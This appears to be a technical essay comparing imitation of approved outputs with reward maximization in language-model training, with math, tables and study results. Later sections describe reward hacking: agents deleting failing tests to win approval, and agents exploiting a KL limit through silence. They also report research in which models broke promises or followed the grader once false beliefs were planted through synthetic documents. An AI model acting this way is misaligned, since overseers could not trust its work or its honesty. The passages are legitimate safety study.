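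The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. Their silence made empty replies from the student more likely, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agents used most of their KL limit early in the conversation. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added little KL divergence. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total KL limit. A limit that looks strict when averaged over tokens can therefore permit a complete change of behavior. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

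A limit of 10 nats allows a model to adopt any behavior that the reference model shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. The experiment shows that an agent can turn a small weakness in an imitator into its own normal behavior, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory, since Mixtral isn't an ideal imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

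Training on approved conversations would have made this much harder. If labelers approved half of all conversations, a kind of conversation that occurred once in 22,000 could have become at most twice as common. The approved-response distribution still includes every flaw that labelers overlook, but training a model to match it doesn't optimize for those flaws.

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the reward maximizer and changing the imitator. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about people assigns to it. If three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and no model within a finite KL divergence of the imitator can take it. If one of the plausible hypotheses correctly describes people's behavior, any model within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of people's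 actual behavior.

When the hypotheses disagree, the imitator's probabilities sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. In theory, these requests become rare over time. However, the imitator can't be computed exactly in practice, and Cohen and colleagues had no approximation good enough to test.

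## What each target produces when labelers approve mediocre responses

A model trained to imitate approved responses can produce mediocre ones even when the labels are accurate and the training succeeds. In the five-response example, labelers approve the plain response 80% of the time because it is adequate, and a model that perfectly imitates approved responses gives it 63% of the time. Most approved responses are plain because the reference model often writes plain responses and labelers usually accept them.

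### The ceiling on imitation

The divergence KL(p+ ‖ p_ref) is the average of ln(a(y) / P(+)) over approved responses. Since a(y) cannot exceed 1, the divergence is at most −ln P(+), so a high approval rate keeps the target close to the reference model. If quality is normally distributed across the reference model's responses, the bound that Aouad and colleagues use then limits the gain in average quality:

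| Approval rate | Largest possible KL | Limit on the gain, in standard deviations | Gain if labelers approve exactly the best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 0.27 nats | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.69 nats | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 2.3 nats | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The last column shows the most that imitation can achieve at each approval rate, because imitation can't make any response more than 1 / P(+) times as likely. If labelers approve three quarters of the responses they see, imitation can't raise the average by half a standard deviation, however good their judgment is.

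Real labelers achieve less, because they don't approve exactly the best responses. Their gain in approval is the variance of a(y) divided by P(+). Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this gain, as a fraction of P(+), equals the chi-squared divergence of p+ from the reference model. This divergence is the average of (p+(y) / p_ref(y) − 1)² over the reference model's responses. In the example it is 0.088, so learned approval rises by 8.8%, from 0.763 to 0.830.

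If the reference model gave only the plain, good and excellent responses, in their present proportions, imitation would raise approval from 0.836 to just 0.839. The gain is even smaller in Russo's example, where two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the starting model picks each half the time. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible improvement.

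The same equality holds at every token. After any opening, imitation changes the next token's probabilities only to the extent that the choice of token affects the chance of eventual approval. Russo suggests using this as a diagnostic, since a developer can compute how much training changed the model without collecting new labels. If the model hardly changed, the labels contained little to learn from. A large change is weaker evidence that the labels were informative, because the equality describes a perfect fit to p+, and a real network can also change because it fitted its data badly.

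Russo calls imitation a conservative form of improvement, which makes sense because the chi-squared divergence penalizes making rare responses common much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the reference model gives a response once in 10,000 tries, a model with the same KL divergence as p+ in the example (0.066 nats) could give it 1.6% of the time. A model limited to the chi-squared divergence of p+ could give it at most 0.3% of the time.

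### What maximization does with the same labels

A reward maximizer can use small differences in approval that barely affect an imitator. With the true approval probabilities as the reward and beta at 0.01, the optimal policy gives the excellent response 97% of the time. In Russo's example, a beta of 0.002 multiplies the odds of the better option by 148, so the model chooses it 99% of the time.

This works because approval rises with quality, and it rises here only because labelers are inconsistent. They reject the plain response one time in five and the excellent one time in twenty. If they applied the same lenient standard consistently and approved every plain, good and excellent response, all three would have the same reward, and the maximizer would keep them in their original proportions at any beta. Two thirds of its responses would be plain, as under imitation.

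Small differences also take many labels to measure. A developer needs about 220 labels for good responses and 220 for excellent ones before the gap between 90% and 95% approval is twice its standard error. Only 5% of the reference model's responses are excellent, so getting 220 of them means labeling about 4,400 samples. A reward model can pool evidence from similar responses and prompts, but only if it can detect features that excellent responses share.

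If labelers can't tell mediocre responses from excellent ones, maximization amplifies whatever else earns approval, as it does with flattery. Suppose 5% of responses are excellent and 20% sound confident, with no connection between the two, and labelers approve 85% of the confident-sounding responses and 80% of the others. With beta at 0.01, 97% of the maximizer's responses sound confident, but still only 5% are excellent. Quality falls if excellent responses tend to sound less confident. If only 10% of them sound confident, compared with 20% of the rest, the excellent share drops to 2.6% at the same beta.

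### A stricter bar

Developers can reduce mediocre responses by setting a stricter standard for approval. Suppose labelers rate responses from 1 to 7, and the developer keeps only those rated 7. Labelers give that rating to 2% of plain responses, 20% of good ones, 70% of excellent ones and no bad ones, so the developer keeps only 9.7% of the reference model's responses. A model that imitates them gives the plain response 12% of the time, the good one 52% and the excellent one 36%. Labelers using the original lenient standard would approve 91% of its responses, compared with 83% under ordinary imitation. However, the developer needs about ten ratings for each response kept, instead of 1.3.

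OpenAI once trained commercial models to imitate approved responses. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, it fine-tuned text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT, on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7. Many people had assumed that the model came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI did train its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes.

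Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. Imitation is limited by the model that supplies the responses, so using better models raised that limit further. It also makes it hard to tell why text-davinci-002 gave narrow, repetitive answers. The post's author had blamed reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning might have caused them instead, or the model might have copied them from earlier models that had been through reinforcement learning.

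A bar can be too strict when ratings vary by chance. If every labeler gives one response a 6, it never passes a bar of 7. If 30% of labelers give another response a 7 and the rest give it a 1, it passes 30% of the time. Russo gives an example with 100 options that produce random scores between 0 and 1. One option averages 0.9 and usually scores close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their scores cluster near 0 and 1. With the bar at 0.8, the best option passes 92% of the time and a typical rival 30%. With the bar at 0.99, the best option passes 1.5% of the time and the rival 6%, so imitating approved responses makes the best option rarer.

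In general, the gain from a substitute standard, relative to the gain from the true one, equals the ratio of their relative spreads times the correlation between them. A stricter bar increases the spread, but past some point the loss in correlation outweighs that increase. In Russo's example the damage is tiny because the average starts at 0.504 and can't fall below 0.5. The damage could be much greater if responses that divide opinion were also worse on average.

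### Graded scores

A single threshold also doesn't reward a model for improving beyond it. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using every threshold at once. For rewards between 0 and 1, its method, TailRL, maximizes the logarithm of the probability that a response scores above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. The logarithm gives more weight to thresholds that the model rarely exceeds.

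In training, each threshold has a fixed amount of credit, which the sampled responses that exceed it share equally. Take four responses that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. All four share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, so each receives 0.05. Three share the next stretch and two the one after, and the best response takes the last 0.4 alone. The totals are 0.05, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.62. Ordinary reinforcement learning would weight the best response 5 times as heavily as the worst, and TailRL weights it 12 times as heavily. (The method then subtracts the group's average from each weight.)

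In a maze task where the starting model succeeded 0.01% of the time, TailRL learned the task and methods that maximize average reward did not. On a task of making programs run faster, models trained with GRPO and RLOO copied the original program, while the best of 1,024 attempts by the TailRL model ran 7.7 times as fast.

Those tasks have scores that a program can measure. The same weighting is risky with a learned reward, because a response that the reward model wrongly ranks first gets most of its group's credit. Partial scores can also mislead when they measure something other than the goal. Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, trained a model to write programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Extra reward for surface features, such as complete code blocks and the required clauses, repeatedly made the final results worse. Yang concludes that such checks should determine which outputs are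 eligible but not add to the reward, though the paper notes that the runs were exploratory and not a matched comparison.

### Comparisons

When labelers would approve either of two responses, it takes far fewer comparisons than approval labels to show which is better. If labelers pick an excellent response over a good one nine times in ten, about ten comparisons reveal a difference that would take hundreds of approval labels to establish. Comparisons also stay informative as the model improves, whereas approval labels become less informative once nearly every response passes.

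One round of imitating the winners of paired comparisons can at most double a response's probability, but a developer can repeat the process with new pairs from the improved model. If labelers always rank the excellent response first, a pair's winner falls short of excellent only when both responses do. Each round therefore squares the share of responses that are not excellent. That share starts at 95%, so excellent responses rise from 5% to 9.8% after one round, 81% after five and 96% after six.

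*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a general version of this. If labelers choose among samples with probabilities that depend on an underlying reward, and each new model trains only on their choices, the models converge to the responses with the highest reward. Repeatedly imitating the chosen responses therefore leads to the same result as maximizing the reward without a penalty.

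Mixing in the original data stops the process earlier. If half of each round's training data comes from the reference model, the excellent response in the example settles at 22%. Other models' output can also interfere. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* reports an experiment on two image generators with conflicting preferences for warm and cool colors. Selecting one model's training images more strictly raised that model's reward and lowered the other's.

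A mistake that labelers share about the best response spreads at the same speed, though a rare response takes longer to become common. If labelers wrongly ranked the deceptive response first, it would make up 0.6% of responses after six rounds, 10% after ten, and 81% after fourteen. A developer who stopped after six rounds would get nearly all of the benefit and little of the harm.

### Filtering again with the same judgments

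A developer with only approval labels can also filter repeatedly, with new samples from the latest model each time. If the approval probabilities stay fixed, the target after n rounds is proportional to

p_ref(y) × a(y)^n.

This is the KL-regularized optimum for the reward ln a(y) with beta at 1/n, so enough rounds of imitation amount to strong reward maximization. These are the results in the example when a network supplies the approvals, including its mistaken 0.999 for the deceptive response:

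| Rounds | Plain | Good | Excellent | Deceptive | True approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 30% | 6% | 0.01% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 35% | 48% | 16% | 0.05% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 25% | 73% | 1.8% | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.7% | 75% | 23% | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 98% | 0.07 |

True approval peaks at about 0.92 after a little over 40 rounds. Earlier rounds have the same effect as a stricter standard for approval, and later rounds mostly amplify the network's error.

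The outcome would change if people labeled responses in every round and examined them properly. They would reject the deceptive response 95% of the time, and the excellent response would reach 98% after 100 rounds. But that is a lot of labeling for a result that six rounds of comparisons achieve.

Chance also matters when samples are finite. A first round of 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of containing no deceptive response, so a real run might lose the deceptive response early. It could also lose a rare good response. Russo proves that an exact round never lowers approval, but warns that the procedure doesn't force exploration, so progress could stall once the model gives too few different responses.

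With an automatic verifier, repeated filtering doesn't change the target but can bring an imperfectly trained model closer to it. Yang used early reinforcement learning to generate outputs, then repeatedly kept the verified ones and fine-tuned on them. The share of problems that the three-billion-parameter model solved on the first try rose from 0.4% to 26.6%. Reinforcement learning from the original model had failed because verified outputs were too rare, but Yang's full method reached 81.5% when it started from the fine-tuned model. The 81.5% comes from a single run in which the model trained on the test problems themselves, using the verifier's feedback.

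### Why imitating one's own approved outputs maximizes approval

Repeated filtering becomes reward maximization for a reason that a short calculation makes clear. Let P_q(+) be the approval rate of the model in training, q, which is the sum of q(y) × a(y) over all responses. The gradient of its logarithm is

gradient of ln P_q(+) = sum of [q(y) × a(y) / P_q(+)] × gradient of ln q(y).

The expression in square brackets is the distribution of q's own approved responses. The right-hand side is the average gradient of ln q(y) over those responses, which is the update for fine-tuning on them. So a small step of fine-tuning q on its own approved responses moves it toward a higher log approval rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for right-or-wrong answers and builds a training method, MaxRL, on it.

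The ceiling on imitation comes from training on a fixed set of responses, not from the supervised loss itself. If all the responses come from the reference model, training converges to p+. If the model generates new ones after every update, training keeps raising approval for as long as it can. Russo derives the same result and points out that the second procedure is REINFORCE, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a different step size.

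For a single prompt, maximizing the logarithm of the approval rate is no different from maximizing the rate itself. With many prompts, the two divide the training effort differently. Raising the success rate on one problem from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the average rate's total but 0.69 to the total of the logarithms. Raising another from 50% to 51% also adds 0.01 to the first total, but only 0.02 to the second. These are the weights that each method gives to a small improvement on a problem:

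| Current success rate | Average reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | Log success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO gives as much weight to problems that the model almost always solves as to those it almost never solves, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

MaxRL needs only a small change to standard training. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the correct answers and divides by the number of samples, while MaxRL divides by the number of correct answers. If one of 16 answers is correct, that answer counts 16 times as much as under REINFORCE. When no answer is correct, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the expected update is the gradient of the log success rate times the chance of at least one success. With 16 samples and a success rate of 1%, that chance is 15%, which is why the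 table has 15 in place of 100. More samples bring the objective closer to the log success rate.

The logarithm also has a direct connection to pass@k. For a success rate p,

ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …,

and (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Maximizing ln p therefore raises pass@k for every k, with weight 1/k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term.

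In one experiment, on a million generated mazes, a small model trained by MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat one trained by RLOO with 128. In another, on grade-school math with 50 passes through a small dataset, RLOO and GRPO improved faster than MaxRL at first but peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 and reached a higher peak. Its pass@k also stayed above the starting model's for much of the run, while pass@k for RLOO and GRPO fell far below it.

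The largest test trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the starting model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same coverage. Yang used the same weighting as MaxRL and saw no large or consistent difference from GRPO's weighting, but those were early runs and not a controlled comparison.

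MaxRL changes how much weight each problem gets in training, but it doesn't correct for labelers who approve mediocre responses. On any one problem, the exact gradient of ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives an approved response, points in the same direction as the gradient of p, so the model passes through the same distributions at a different speed. Approved responses that are already common still gain the most probability, and the mediocre ones count as full successes.

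### The limits of the reference model

Training on a model's own outputs can only reinforce what the model produces, however strict the standard. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this restricted models trained with a verifier. The study compared open models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family and with up to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

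The trained models did better with one attempt and the starting models did better with many, usually somewhere between tens and hundreds. One of their experiments trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tracked both measures:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
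| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 steps added 3 points to pass@1 on new problems and took more than 4 off pass@256.

Lucky guesses explain little of the starting models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models could solve. The starting model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems.

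Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On a competition exam with 30 problems, the starting model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models. The evidence for this is weaker than the pass@k results, because they used only two problems to measure how likely the starting model was to produce the trained model's reasoning. The programming problem that only the trained model solved is also a small exception, though it could be due to chance in sampling.

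The trained models in these experiments were far below the ceiling. Under p+, pass@1 on the training problems would be at least 67%, the starting model's pass@256, but the GRPO model reached only 42.5%. On new problems, pass@1 for all six reinforcement learning methods that Yue and colleagues compared was more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. Better training could therefore have raised pass@1 much further without teaching the models any new reasoning.

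Imitating a different model let a model solve problems it otherwise could not. Yue and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system. It outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts per problem. As with text-davinci-002's training samples, the source of the responses mattered as much as the rule for selecting them.

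These measurements come from particular open models and training runs from 2025, and they don't establish a limit on what current AI can learn. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and leave open whether much longer training or multi-turn interaction would change it. MaxRL improved pass@k over its starting models, which shows that coverage need not decline. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

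## What changes when the model acts over many steps

A language model working as an agent takes many steps, such as reading a file, running a program and editing code. Labelers or tests usually evaluate only the finished episode. To imitate approved episodes, the model must choose each step before anyone knows whether the episode will earn approval.

### The next-step rule

Let h be everything that has happened so far in an episode and s a possible next step. Write P(+ | h) for the chance that labelers will approve the finished episode if the reference model continues from h. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each step under exact imitation:

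p+(s | h) = p_ref(s | h) × P(+ | h, s) / P(+ | h).

A model that imitates approved episodes gives each step the reference model's probability, times the chance of approval after the step, divided by the chance before it. The chance after one step is also the chance before the next, so the intermediate chances cancel when the step probabilities are multiplied over a whole episode. This leaves the reference model's probability for the episode times a(y) / P(+), the same factor that imitation applies to a complete response.

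Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. The reference model starts by reading the failing test 20% of the time, and labelers approve 80% of those episodes. Otherwise it starts editing immediately, and labelers approve 25% of those episodes. The overall approval rate is 36%, so an agent that exactly imitates the approved episodes reads the test first 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.36, or 44% of the time. Reading the test becomes more common because it tends to lead to work that labelers approve, even if they have no opinion about the step itself.

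Imitating approved episodes therefore requires looking ahead, just as maximizing reward does. Fine-tuning on approved episodes builds a forecast of approval into the model's next-step probabilities, so the model doesn't have to search through possible futures. When the model writes every step itself, as in an ordinary text response, the KL-regularized optimum follows the same rule, except that the average of exp(r / beta) over the reference model's continuations replaces the chance of approval.

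Imitation can increase an episode's probability far more if the filter applies to steps than if it applies to whole episodes. If labelers approve 80% of whole episodes, imitation can make an episode at most 1.25 times as likely. If they instead judge each of 20 steps separately and approve 80% at each, the limits multiply, and an episode can become up to 87 times as likely.

### Conditioning on luck

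An agent's episodes also contain events it doesn't control, such as users' replies and changes to websites and prices. Filtering selects for lucky events as well as good decisions, but the trained model can only copy the decisions.

Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 90 or a gamble that pays 100 with 1% probability and otherwise nothing. If a developer trains a model to imitate only the episodes that earned 100, the model will always gamble, because the agent gambled in every one of those episodes. It will earn 1 on average, while a model that maximizes expected reward will take the 90.

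A stricter standard makes the model worse here. If the developer had instead kept every episode that earned at least 50, and the reference model chose each option half the time, the imitator would take the sure payment 99% of the time.

This problem is well known in research on return-conditioned supervised learning, where the *return* is the total reward in an episode. Developers train a model to predict the next action from the situation and the episode's eventual return, then set the return to a high value when they use the model. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the next-step rule for these models, which condition on the return instead of on approval. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the rule to several returns at once, such as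 one for performance and one for safety, so a developer can request a value for each.

Requesting a return of 90 solves the problem in the example, but choosing a better target doesn't always help. In another case from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an episode either succeeds or fails. With illustrative numbers, a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, and the reference model picks the good action only 10% of the time. Successful episodes are then equally likely to contain either action, because the bad action is tried nine times as often but succeeds one-ninth as often. A model that imitates those episodes picks the good action half the time and succeeds half the time, although always picking the good action would succeed 90% of the time. Repeated filtering helps here, raising the good action's share to 90% after a second round and 99% after a third. It would not help the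 gambler, because every episode that earns 100 still contains the gamble.

The forecast in the next-step rule also assumes that the reference model will take the remaining steps. Suppose option A succeeds half the time by chance, while option B succeeds only if the next move is right, and the reference model makes that move 10% of the time. If the reference model chooses A and B equally often, 83% of its successful episodes contain A. The imitator therefore chooses A 83% of the time and succeeds 58% of the time, even though it would always succeed after B, because every successful episode with B contains the right move. With success as the reward and beta at 0.05, the KL-regularized optimum accounts for its own improved play after B and chooses B more than 99.9% of the time.

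Some methods for maximizing reward have the same problem. A developer can weight whole episodes by exp(r / beta) and fine-tune on them, as in the supervised method that Fan tested. In the example with the sure 90, with both options equally common and beta at 2, the resulting model gambles 60% of the time, because exp(100 / 2) is about 148 times exp(90 / 2), which more than offsets the 1% chance of winning. Reinforcement learning with the same beta would almost never gamble, because it averages the reward over wins and losses before comparing the options.

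Labeling each episode with the average return of its choices, instead of the return it happened to earn, would remove the effect of luck. The gamble would then be labeled 1, and asking for a high return would not select it. But someone has to estimate those averages, and the estimate is itself an inferred reward. Human labelers can also keep luck out of their labels by judging whether a decision was sensible, regardless of how it turned out.

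### When conditioning is sound

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned model comes close to the return a developer requests if three conditions hold:

- The data must contain the requested return. From every starting situation, the policy that produced the data earns it with probability at least α.
- Actions must have nearly predictable results. At each step, the chance of an unexpected reward or next situation is at most ε.
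- The request must stay consistent, which means that after each reward the developer subtracts it from the return still requested.

If an episode has H steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the request by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

When results are fully predictable, ε (the chance that a step has an unexpected result) is zero, and the model earns exactly the return the developer requests. If that is the highest possible return, its behavior is optimal. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε rises. In a 20-step task with a maximum return of 20 points, where 1% of episodes reach the requested return, the model falls short of the request by at most 4.1 points if ε is 1 in 10,000. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the bound is 41 points, which guarantees nothing because only 20 points are available.

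A model writing a proof for a verifier fully meets the condition on predictable results, because adding a token always changes the text in the same way and the verifier always gives the same proof the same verdict. An agent that deals with people, or with software that other people are changing, does not meet this condition, because the same action can have different results. Evidence that filtered fine-tuning works on single responses is therefore only weak evidence that it works for agents.

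Even when actions have predictable results, the data may not contain the return that a developer needs to request. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case with a good branch and a bad one. On the good branch, the right action earns 1 point but appears in the data only 10% of the time. On the bad branch, the right action earns half a point and appears 50% of the time. Earning 3 points takes three successes in a row on the good branch or six on the bad one. Six successes at 50% are about 16 times as likely as three at 10%, so requesting 3 points steers the model toward the bad branch. Only requests for totals too high for the bad branch steer it toward the good one, and with 20-step episodes, such totals occur less than about once in 10 billion episodes.

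Dynamic programming, which estimates the value of each step and works backward from the end, needs only examples of the individual steps and can combine the good first half of one episode with the good second half of another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that return-conditioned models can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. Filtered fine-tuning has a similar limitation, because the filter discards both episodes if both failed overall.

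They also find that return conditioning improves with more data at a similar rate to imitating only the top few percent of episodes. In their bound for return conditioning, the error from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving that error takes 16 times as many episodes. They conclude that return conditioning is unlikely to be a general solution but is promising where results are predictable and the data already contain good behavior.

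### Is imitation safer?

Some alignment researchers prefer conditioning to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because they think it is safer. In their view, RLHF turns a model into a kind of agent that steers text toward high-scoring outcomes, while conditioning trains it to predict highly rated text. A developer can also request a score that people regularly achieve instead of the highest possible one. Like a quantilizer, the model then samples from many ordinary ways of doing well, most of which don't exploit the raters' mistakes.

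Those who make this case concede that conditional prediction is a harder task, so performance tends to be worse. The model still exploits raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. If the highest-scoring behavior is harmful, it is harmful whichever method finds it. They also think both approaches have problems for agents that act in the real world.

The next-step rule weakens the distinction between predicting and steering. An exact imitator of approved episodes also favors steps that make approval more likely, including steps that mislead the labeler. Suppose the task is to make a program pass its tests, and the reference model deletes a failing test in 1% of episodes. Labelers notice only that the remaining tests pass, and approve 90% of these episodes, compared with 60% of the others. One round of imitation raises the deletion rate from 1% to 1.5%,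 while maximizing approval with beta at 0.05 raises it to 80%. As with flattery, imitation steers the agent toward the bad behavior much less than maximization does, unless the developer filters repeatedly. After 12 rounds with the same approval rates, the agent deletes a failing test in 57% of episodes.

A simpler argument for imitation is that the model won't deliberately do anything its demonstrator wouldn't do, while a model trained by RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to earn reward. This argument is good when the demonstrator is careful and the imitation is accurate. But Cohen and colleagues showed that a model can imitate very well by the usual measures and still sometimes do things no person would.

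The argument is weaker when the model imitates approved outputs of a reference model, because the reference model may have harmful habits of its own and labelers remove only the ones they notice. The 1 / P(+) limit on how much more common a harmful action can become still applies, however good the action looks to labelers. But it holds only for a single round, and only when the model imitates the reference model's own episodes. If the reference model learned to exploit graders during earlier reinforcement learning, imitating its approved outputs can pass the habit on.

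Hubinger and colleagues raise a related problem in their work on conditioning predictive models. A model that predicts human text can safely supply work that people might plausibly have produced. But when a prompt calls for work well beyond human ability, the most accurate prediction may be text that an AI system would write, and that system might have harmful aims. They therefore don't expect conditioning to be a safe route to abilities far above human level. A model trained on approved model outputs has this problem from the start, because every example in its data comes from an AI system.

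Some also claim that RLHF is more likely than imitation to produce deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only to serve some other goal. As evidence, people have cited RLHF models that object to being shut down, but this is weak support because a model can voice that objection without having a hidden goal. A better test would be to change what a model believes about its training and check whether its behavior changes too.

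### Testing for reward-seeking

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI have run a test of this kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically.

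The researchers therefore generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, to give models the false belief that the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader wants list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and users want ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader.

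Both preferences have to appear in the documents. In early experiments with only one preference, models often inferred that the other authorities wanted the same thing, so a change in style could have been an attempt to please users. The documents never described how AI models behave, because the models might simply have copied such a description. Højmark and colleagues used training instead of prompts because a model may disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognize it as a test.

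They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. With three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions, each checkpoint required 36 separately trained models. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over each of the other three authorities grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. Preferences among the other three authorities changed comparatively little.

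The most striking result concerns honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these were swapped. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
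|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test that tempted models to falsify regulatory reports gave a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior, even though the same documents said leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty depended on what it believed would earn reward, so that honesty is a poor basis for trusting it where nobody is grading.

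Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained by reinforcement learning until they cheated on programming tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected this model less.

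The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents might also have had side effects. Some documents may have been more convincing than others, but this can't easily explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verified answers. So reinforcement learning may not always make a model reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could simply reflect a poor setup.

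### Why training might spread reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning doesn't directly favor reward-seeking over other strategies that earn the same reward. One explanation for why reward-seeking spreads is that it works in many environments. Suppose a model has a habit that succeeds in only one environment and is initially 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader, which succeeds everywhere. Each update raises the odds of every strategy that succeeded in that environment by 1%. After 1,000 updates in one environment, the habit is still 100 times as common. If the 1,000 updates are instead split equally among ten environments, each with its own habit, each habit is reinforced 100 times and reasoning about the grader is reinforced 1,000 times. Reasoning about the grader ends up about 77 times as common as any one habit.

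*Physics of RL* develops this hypothesis in a toy mathematical model, where reward-seeking becomes dominant by the end of training if the environments are varied enough, however rare it was at the start. In December 2026, van der Weij and his coauthors introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They use it to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. It can help explain a result like the one for o3, but it doesn't establish that this is what happened in that run.

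Selection can also spread a trait that earns no reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In a small simulation with GRPO, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a second trait was correlated with quality. That trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not spread if no action displayed it at the start.

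For one exact round of imitation, the equation takes a simple form. If t(y) measures some trait of an episode, its average changes by

covariance of t(y) and a(y) across the reference model's episodes / P(+).

In the deleted-test example, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.30, or about 0.003. Dividing this by the approval rate of 0.603 gives the rise of half a percentage point. Filtered fine-tuning therefore also selects for reward-seeking whenever reward-seeking episodes are approved more often than others, though the effect is usually weak in a single round.

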